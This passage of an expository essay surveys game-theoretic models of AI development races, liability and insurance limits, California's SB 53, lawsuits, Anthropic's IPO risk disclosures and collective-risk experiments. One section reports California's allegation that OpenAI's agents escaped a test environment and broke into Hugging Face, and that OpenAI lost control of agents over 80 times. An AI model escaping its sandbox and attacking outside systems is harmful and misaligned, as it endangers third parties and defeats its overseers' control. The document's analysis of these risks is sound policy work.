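A loss cannot cancel out if a player can escape it by being careful. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race with such a loss in *To regulate or not*. Two developers work through a series of steps towards a prize. One that skips safety precautions moves faster but may suffer a disaster, which wipes out everything it has gained but leaves a careful rival unharmed. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate their best strategy, and Han and colleagues work out which behavior spreads.

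In a short race, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers are better off all being careful once the chance of disaster exceeds 33 percent. But carefulness spreads only above 78 percent, and between those two thresholds recklessness spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off. With five developers, the 78 percent threshold rises to 94 percent, because a careful developer is more likely to face at least one reckless rival.

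Even a private disaster is therefore a weak deterrent in this model, because a reckless developer can lose only its winnings, and a careful one that falls behind has hardly any winnings to protect. The deterrent would be much stronger for people who feared for their lives.

Han and colleagues also tested a shared disaster, which takes away the careful rival's earnings too. This made little difference in short races, because the careful developer had already lost the prize. It made recklessness more common in long races, where earnings along the way matter most. Some developers are careful until they see a rival cut corners. If nobody checks for unsafe work and costs and earnings take the paper's usual values, its formulas imply that these developers prevail over reckless ones when the chance of disaster is above 25 percent for a private disaster, or above 50 percent for a fully shared one.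 Sharing the loss removes part of the reward for being careful, as in Tan's model.

Han and colleagues count the extra risk-taking in long races as a benefit because it speeds up useful innovation. But their measure of social welfare includes only the competitors' payoffs, so it leaves out any harm a disaster does to the public.

Recklessness also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the private disaster but no longer has every developer compete with every other. Recklessness was much rarer when a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few.

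### When the rival might hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) again assumes a fully shared loss but lets the rival hold back. Two states each choose a baseline or accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear the same loss from the added danger.

Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two states moving at the same pace are equally likely to come first, while a state that stays at the baseline against an accelerating rival has a 30 percent chance. One state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

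| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State stays at baseline | 60 | 44 − shared cost |
| State accelerates | 76 − shared cost | 60 − shared cost |

If the rival accelerates, the state bears the shared loss whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its choice, just as in Tan's model. The state accelerates too, because that is worth 16 more. But if the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating brings the loss on both of them, so the state holds back if the loss is more than 16.

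With a shared loss of 10, each state does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. With a shared loss of 30, there are two stable outcomes, where neither state gains by changing course alone. Either both hold back and get 60 each, or both accelerate and get 30 each. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. A large shared loss makes restraint stable but does not guarantee that the states will reach it.

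A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reaches the same conclusion with simpler payoffs. If the rival pauses, building superhuman AI is worth the gamble only when the chance of doom is below

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + loss from doom).

For someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10 percent. This limit doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a rival that has paused cannot win. The essay uses this to answer the claim that a pause would make sense only if doom were more likely than not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race between states could create conditions for cooperation.

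Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once the race is under way each player should expect its rival to accelerate. This explains why the results differ, but it does not show that the rival's pace is fixed. Competitors in the middle of a race might still slow down if they expected the others to do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," which, if he meant it, describes a coordination game.

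The model by Abraham and colleagues may also make the race look harder to escape than it is. It assumes that a second accelerating state adds no danger to what the first causes, though they point out that two could be more dangerous than one. In the example, if the second state's acceleration added a further shared loss of more than 16, that state would do better to hold back even if its rival were racing.

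Repeated decisions can also sustain restraint. In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the states earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each state can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can keep both from accelerating, as long as they earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate. The threat works only if each state can tell whether the other is accelerating.

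### Firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment in response to each other. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total progress it has made.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate, but more slowly than capability grows at full speed, so a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds it. The distance above safety is the leader's capability minus this threshold. When the distance is zero or less, there is no danger. When it is positive, so is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate may stay constant or increase with distance. During a pause, existing capabilities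 remain dangerous until the threshold catches up with them.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink, though more slowly, as its rival's capability grows. When the firms pace, they move only as fast as the safety threshold allows, which avoids the danger but sacrifices some profit growth. If both slow down, each firm is partly compensated because its rival's slower progress does less harm to its profits. A firm that slows down alone loses the same growth without that compensation.

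This gives two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − speed of safety) × (growth from own progress − damage from rival's progress)

upper cutoff = (1 − speed of safety) × growth from own progress.

Fudenberg and Koh compare the effective hazard with two cutoffs. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard, which may change. The paper mostly studies firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current state of safety. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, such firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

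In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half of full speed, the growth rate from a firm's own progress is 2, and the damage from its rival's progress is 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the resulting cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the firms could end up either racing or pacing. If they start level with each other and with safety, each gets a payoff, relative to its initial profits, of 0.40 if they pace and 0.34 if they race. Both firms therefore prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

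Faster safety progress can end racing because it leaves the firms with less to gain by outrunning it. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed and the hazard were constant at 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and increases steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

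The model does not specify a unit of time. If the unit is a year, the firms' profits in the example multiply by about 2.7 each year when both race, and the original cutoffs correspond to constant annual disaster risks of 39 and 63 percent. Firms could therefore find racing irresistible at a level of risk that almost anyone else would consider intolerable, because a disaster costs them only future profits, which racing makes grow very fast. The figures depend heavily on that growth rate, which Fudenberg and Koh chose for illustration.

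### The leader's choice and the follower's

Tan's cancellation still occurs in this model. Suppose two firms are level and one is certain to keep racing. If the other slows down, the frontier advances just as fast and the risk is unchanged, so slowing down only costs it profits, whatever the hazard rate.

When a firm with a lead slows down, by contrast, the frontier slows too until the rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is 0.1 units of capability ahead and level with the safety threshold. Pacing gives it a safe period of 0.2 units of time, or about ten weeks if the unit is a year. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from pacing until it is caught and then racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately, so the safe period is not quite worth the lost lead. Above the upper cutoff,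 the danger is great enough that a safe period like this can be worth losing the lead.

If the rival will instead slow down once it has caught up, the leader's restraint can lead to permanent safety. How much a leader's racing adds to the risk therefore depends partly on the size of its lead and partly on what the rival does after catching up.

A follower adds nothing directly to the risk until it takes the lead, but its speed affects the leader's choice. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races at full speed until the firms are level, while the leader may wait for it. Waiting would be less attractive to the leader if the follower were slower. The follower's racing therefore makes cooperation easier, which is unusual, but only if the follower stops racing once it draws level. A leader that expects it to race on has less reason to wait.

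Pacing may also come too late. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, a pause would have to last a long time, and the firms would remain in danger throughout. The leader then keeps racing, even if it would have paced under the same hazard profile from a safer starting point.

### What rivals can see

All of this assumes each firm can see what the other is doing. But AI companies usually have internal models they have not released, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a new capability remains hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks an understanding to pace can race throughout this period without its rival noticing. By the time the rival responds, it cannot catch up even at full speed.

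Pacing is impossible below the lower cutoff and possible above the upper one, regardless of the delay. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates and discount rate from the example and a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.6 units of time, or seven months if the unit is a year. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum falls to about one month, because cheating is more tempting when racing is less dangerous, so a rival needs to find out sooner.

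Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, could work inside the companies. Their calculation assumes that hidden capabilities pose no risk until deployment, so it leaves out the harm that a real internal system could cause before its release.

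*Racing to Ruin* examines the same problem when stopping is permanent. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, development never goes beyond a definite limit. The limit is the point where a little more progress, with the rival standing still, would raise a firm's profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster it would add. For example, the firms may continue if another month of development would raise profits by 2 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, but they stop if the chance is 3 percent. Each firm can safely stop first because it knows that the other will notice and prefer to stop too.

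This reasoning fails when news of a stop travels too slowly. There are then equilibria in which neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, whatever the danger, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race until disaster occurs.

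Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for confirmation before stopping itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

Tan sees another drawback to monitoring near the end of a race. A leader that can see its rival is years from AGI can put safety first. But a laggard that sees the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to lose if the leader finishes first.

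## What a catastrophe would cost the developer that caused it

In race models, the modeller chooses the size of the private loss. A real developer's private loss consists of what its owners would lose and what the people who run it would lose personally.

### The most that shareholders can lose

Shareholders have limited liability. If a company fails, they lose the value of their shares, but its creditors cannot pursue them for the rest of its debts. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can therefore pay at most a tenth of it. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay a court award in full "judgment-proof". Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that such parties tend to take too little care.

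Suppose a safety programme costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $100 billion of expected damage, so it is worth the money. Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, but it can't pay more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion would therefore save only 1 percent of its value, or $10 billion, and would skip the programme. The company would have to be worth $5 trillion to break even.

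Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if its care fell below the legal standard. If courts expect a careful company to run the programme, running it removes the whole liability, which saves the company 2 percent of its value instead of 1 percent. The programme would then be worthwhile for a company worth $2.5 trillion. Shavell concluded that negligence works better than strict liability for parties that cannot pay in full. But a court would have to decide how careful a frontier developer should have been, which is hard when the technology is new.

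Shavell (2005) points out that people with too few assets also engage in dangerous activities too often. Racing is a dangerous activity, so making developers liable for accidents may leave them racing too much even if it makes them somewhat more careful.

Shareholders lose nothing more once damage exceeds the company's value, so human extinction would cost them no more money than bankruptcy. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability might still reduce that risk indirectly, but only if the carelessness that could end in extinction first causes smaller accidents whose surviving victims can sue.

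### Charging for the risk in advance

Shavell (2005) analyses two remedies that regulators can impose before any harm occurs: minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance. If an insurer covers damage of $1 trillion and estimates the yearly chance of a claim at 1 percent, a fair premium is $10 billion a year. A developer that halves the risk saves $5 billion a year immediately, whether or not a disaster happens.

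The insurer has to be able to tell that the risk has halved. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never gained the means to verify their customers' security well enough to improve it. For AI, insurers also lack reliable data on past incidents, according to EconoFact. Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, reports that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies.

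In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Much smaller claims already strain the market. Semafor reported that Anthropic was going to pay part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds.

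Insurance would not make a developer pay for the risk of extinction. An insurer that covered extinction would never have to pay a claim, so competition would push premiums towards zero. Only a government charge, such as a tax on risk or the forfeitable deposit that Tan proposes, could make the developer pay.

Charging the developer the full price of the risk it adds is impossible, since the 0.5 points of added risk in the first section's example came to $400 trillion. But a charge only has to exceed the developer's net gain to change its decision, and that gain was $45 billion, or 4.5 percent of the company's value.

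The harder task is to estimate how much risk a developer adds. At $90 billion per percentage point, a developer whose racing adds 0.5 points would be charged $45 billion. If the regulator estimated the added risk at only 0.1 points, it would charge $9 billion and the developer would race.

### What the law reaches now

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk mainly by regulating what developers disclose. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain unsupervised conduct by the AI, or an AI that escapes control.

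Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing these risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

A large developer that breaks SB 53's rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million (California Assembly analysis). The $50 billion expected gain from racing in the first section's example would cover 50,000 maximum penalties. The penalties are for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the plan, so a developer that meets these requirements can race without paying anything under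 SB 53.

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on older, broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. It concerns a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents, meant to stay inside a test environment, broke into the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

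Bonta blames a culture that put rapid development ahead of safety and argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists call such a cost an externality. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). California still has to prove these allegations.

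The remedies sought in the suit are financial penalties and court orders to stop the conduct and remove the danger. Such orders could deter a developer far more than a fine, because the resulting delay could eliminate the whole expected gain from racing.

An order that slowed only OpenAI might also let a less careful rival take the lead. A separate suit could avoid that problem. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits ask a California court for an order against five developers together, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

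Suing executives personally gets around limited liability. In June 2026, Florida sued both OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But even the richest executive has less money than a trillion-dollar company.

### What Anthropic told its investors

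In its filing, Anthropic is unusually blunt with investors about the danger. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside the company share the concern, according to Nolan. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in the filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

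An IPO filing is meant to tell investors what they might lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's filing says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second document to cover them. Disclosure alone would not make Anthropic pay for those risks. If anything, a clear warning helps protect a company if shareholders later complain that it misled them.

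Investors also have little reason to mark down a company's shares because of the risk of extinction. Suppose an investor puts that risk at 10 percent and considers swapping Anthropic shares for government bonds. The bonds would be as useless as the shares if humanity died out, and the shares would have lost nothing if it survived. The risk therefore gives the investor no reason to prefer the bonds, unless selling the shares would itself slow AI development. Investors have more reason to mark down shares for the risk of a large accident that people survive, because it could ruin one company while leaving their other holdings intact.

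### What the people in charge would lose

Human extinction would kill the developer's executives along with everyone else. Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from choices such as how much extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each require $1,000 to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. Polborn stresses that this does not mean anyone would agree to certain death for $10 million.

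At a value of $10 million per life, a self-interested person should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. Charles Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than a year of economic output per person in the United States. If the danger falls within the next two decades, avoiding it would justify spending about 5 percent of output every year, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

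Many employees of a leading developer could gain far more than that from winning. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of shares that would double in value if the company won. In the first section's example, racing raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth $250,000 to the engineer. It also raises the engineer's chance of death by 0.5 points, which costs $50,000 at the usual value of a life. With these probabilities, anyone who stood to gain more than $1 million from a win would have a financial reason to race.

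This comparison fails for the very rich. A founder with $20 billion would pay much more than $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, and a second $20 billion would change the founder's life far less than the first. A better guide is the largest chance of death the founder would accept for a certain doubling of wealth. If that is 5 percent, the founder should accept at most about 0.26 percentage points of added risk for a 5-point better chance of doubling. Racing adds 0.5 points, so the founder should hold back. If the founder would accept a 20 percent chance of death, the limit rises to 1.25 points and the founder should race.

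Self-preservation could therefore restrain a rich founder more than a well-paid engineer, if the founder is motivated by money. But founders may also want power, fame or a place in history, which may not lose their appeal as quickly as money does.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones shows that the extinction risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should use the AI for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, they should stop far sooner and accept a much smaller risk. But if AI also makes people live longer, they should accept a large risk even in the second case, because extra years of life do not lose their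 value in the same way.

### Risking a life to lengthen it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for longer lives further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die eventually without some medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut their risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it now rather than never then increases life expectancy if

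(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 years > 40 years,

which is true for any chance below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

An early launch looks better than it should when the only alternative is never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table shows his answers when the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year.

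| Chance of extinction if launched now | Best delay, counting all years equally | Best delay, discounting the future by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom also models cases with a burst of safety progress once researchers have a system capable of AGI to study. In many of these cases, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before deployment. A developer that cites this plan as a reason to race would still need to pause, and a leader with a close rival may be unable to do so.

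These results give people a selfish reason to want AGI soon. They give a much weaker reason to want a particular company to build it, because that company's racing helps people only by bringing the cures forward. At a 20 percent risk, Bostrom's assumptions imply that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. Racing that adds 0.5 points therefore leaves people alive today no worse off only if it brings the launch forward by about three months or more.

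Even three months is probably too low, because in the model everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would be 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, but the essay's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year. At that lower rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by a little over half a percentage point, and racing would have to bring the launch forward by nearly a year.

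A more fundamental objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. More people die during a year's delay, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Someone who gives those generations substantial weight would wait much longer for a small reduction in risk. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says other factors matter to the overall decision. His argument therefore does more to explain why a self-interested executive might accept a high risk than to justify imposing that risk on others.

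### How danger affects patience

A developer that discounts the future by 5 percent a year gives a catastrophe ten years away 61 percent of the weight it would give the same catastrophe today. The profits from racing may arrive much sooner, so discounting the future more heavily makes racing more attractive.

In Bostrom's basic model, impatience has the opposite effect, as the last column of the table shows. The reward is centuries of extra life, mostly in the distant future, while the danger comes at launch. An impatient person gives less weight to those centuries and so prefers to wait for a safer launch. Impatience can instead favor an earlier launch if life after superintelligence is also much better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

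In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude that a higher risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. They argue that the risk makes people discount the future more heavily, since they are less likely to be alive to enjoy it. People can partly offset the prospect of their own deaths by having children who outlive them, but extinction would kill the children too.

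Removing a given amount of extinction risk this year adds less to humanity's expected future when the yearly risk is higher. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about another 100 years, and removing one percentage point of risk this year adds about one year. If the chance is 5 percent a year, humanity can expect only about another 20 years, and the same reduction adds about a fifth of a year.

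Executives who think catastrophe is likely may therefore be no more cautious than those who think it is unlikely. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, and Anthropic is still building frontier models. One possible explanation is Growiec and Prettner's argument. Another is that the total risk can be high whether a particular company adds a lot to it or a little.

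### Which discount matters most

A developer can count less than the full harm of a catastrophe because its liability is limited, it is impatient, it believes it adds little risk, or it disregards the lives of others. The table gives an illustrative size for each effect.

| Reason for the discount | Example | How many times smaller the loss looks |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | A $1 trillion company causes $10 trillion of damage | 10 |
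| Time | The catastrophe is ten years away, and the developer discounts by 5% a year | 1.6 |
| Belief | The developer thinks it adds 0.05 points of risk when it really adds 0.5 | 10 |
| Other people's lives | Extinction kills 8 billion people, and the developer counts only its own $1 trillion value | 80,000 |

The last figure values each life at $10 million, which makes the total loss $80,000 trillion. Even if the value per life were a hundred times lower, ignoring other people would make the loss 800 times smaller, a far larger reduction than in any of the other examples. Counting the lives of 10,000 of the developer's own employees at $10 million each would add $100 billion to the private loss, raising it by only a tenth.

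Limited liability matters most in disasters after which courts still function and victims can sue. If the developer in the first section's example had to pay for all of a $10 trillion disaster, its expected loss would be $50 billion, the same as its expected gain, so it would break even. Abolishing limited liability would make no difference in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

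A developer could still decide to race despite all of this, because its estimate of how much risk it adds has no lower limit. Even one that valued every life at $10 million would race if it thought it was adding less than about 0.00006 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, or that its racing made the world safer.

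## Experiments in which a group can lose everything together

Race models assume that players calculate their best move. Experiments with real money show what people do when everyone would share a loss and each person can only partly affect how likely it is. Most of these experiments were designed with climate change in mind, but AI developers face the same basic conflict, since whoever holds back gives something up and everyone benefits.

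### The collective-risk dilemma

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard version of this experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each group had six students, who started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group's target was €120. If the fund reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all of it, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, money in a successful fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so some players may have contributed for that reason too.

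An equal share of the target is €20. If the other five players give €20 each, the last player's €20 decides whether the group reaches the target. The last player is certain to keep €20 after giving that share, but can keep €40 by giving nothing if the group is lucky enough to avoid losing everything.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected payoff from giving €20 | Expected payoff from giving nothing | Groups that reached the target |
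|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

For a player who cares only about the average payoff, contributing pays when the chance of loss is above 50 percent. Groups did contribute more when the risk was higher. At 10 percent, players who give nothing end up richer on average, so it was sensible for groups to miss the target. At 90 percent, half of the groups still fell short, even though members of a successful group kept €20 on average, five times what they could expect if nobody gave anything.

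A contribution pays only if it might decide the outcome, so a player who is sure the group will fail regardless should give nothing. When the chance of loss is 90 percent, though, the player has to be very sure. If the others cannot reach the target alone, giving €20 pays as long as it has more than an 11 percent chance of making the group succeed. At that threshold, the player's marginal contribution to the chance of loss is 10 percentage points. The threshold is low because money that a player holds back in a failing group will probably be lost anyway. At a 50 percent chance of loss, the player would have to be certain that the €20 would make the group succeed to break even.

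### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players do not know how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 poker chips to contribute or cash in. Ten chips were worth €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too few, each player lost €15. The players first announced how much they planned to contribute, then made their actual contributions in a single round.

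When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In another 20 groups, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Sixteen of these groups gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent, but all four still suffered it. With the size of the loss fixed, making the threshold uncertain reduced the average group contribution from 151 chips to 77.

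Uncertainty has this effect because it makes each chip reduce the risk only slightly. If the threshold is exactly 150 and the others have given 149, one more chip saves the player who gives it €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 (1 percent of €15) to the player who gives it. Every chip also returns €0.05 to each player, so the giver gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1. The group of ten gets back €2, so everyone would gain if everyone gave, but each player does better by holding back.

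The cheap chips alone can't reduce the risk either, because even if all ten players give all of theirs, the total is 100, which is just too low. A player who then withdraws a cheap chip saves €0.10 and gives up €0.05, for a net gain of €0.05.

The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty a group can cope with. An expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range to test a dividing line of this kind. The table compares the value of an expensive chip that falls within the range with the success rates in that experiment. The success rates are from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

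| Possible thresholds | Fall in risk from one more chip | Value of a €1 chip to its giver | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 100 points, if it is the 150th | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | 5 points | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | €0.20 | 0% |

The average threshold is 150 in every row, and only the marginal contribution of a chip changes. Cooperation disappears once a chip costs its giver more than it is worth to them. AI developers' situation probably resembles the rows near the bottom of the table, because nobody can say which level of capability would be too dangerous or which month of racing would reach it.

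Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. In Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged when both the threshold and the loss were known. When only the threshold was uncertain, the average group pledged 158 chips and gave 77.

### A milder result from a later experiment

Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game with 240 people at an Australian university, in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90 percent of any money they had left if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three of ten groups contributed at least $120.

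The uncertain groups did better than that comparison suggests. They had no particular reason to aim for $120, and the best total for the group as a whole was about $107. They gave $101 on average, far more than the $11 that the researchers' model predicts for self-interested players. Uncertainty weakened cooperation here but destroyed it in the poker-chip experiments. This may be because these players could watch one another for ten rounds, while the students with the chips chose only once.

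Halfway through, some groups also received a warning that narrowed the range. Seven of ten groups reached $120 when the new range was $108 to $132, but only four did when it was $84 to $156. With so few groups, even the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. Only two of the seven successful groups gave the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

### Experiments framed as an AI race

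Few experiments have put people in an AI race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front when the race ended won a large prize.

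Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. A winner who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. The loser kept its earnings whether or not the winner had a setback. The experiment therefore includes the prize that Milinski's game lacks, but it has no shared catastrophe.

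Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. In one version of their model, where players copy successful strategies with few errors, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent reduces Unsafe choices from 98 percent to 2 percent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

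The rival's behavior was a better predictor. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This looks like a positive response effect, but it may not be causal, because Fernández Domingos and Han did not assign the rivals' moves at random and looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed.

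The evidence that players who fall behind turn to Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only in an analysis that also accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

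### AI models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same two-player race with seven AI models. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 to 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, a small model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory.

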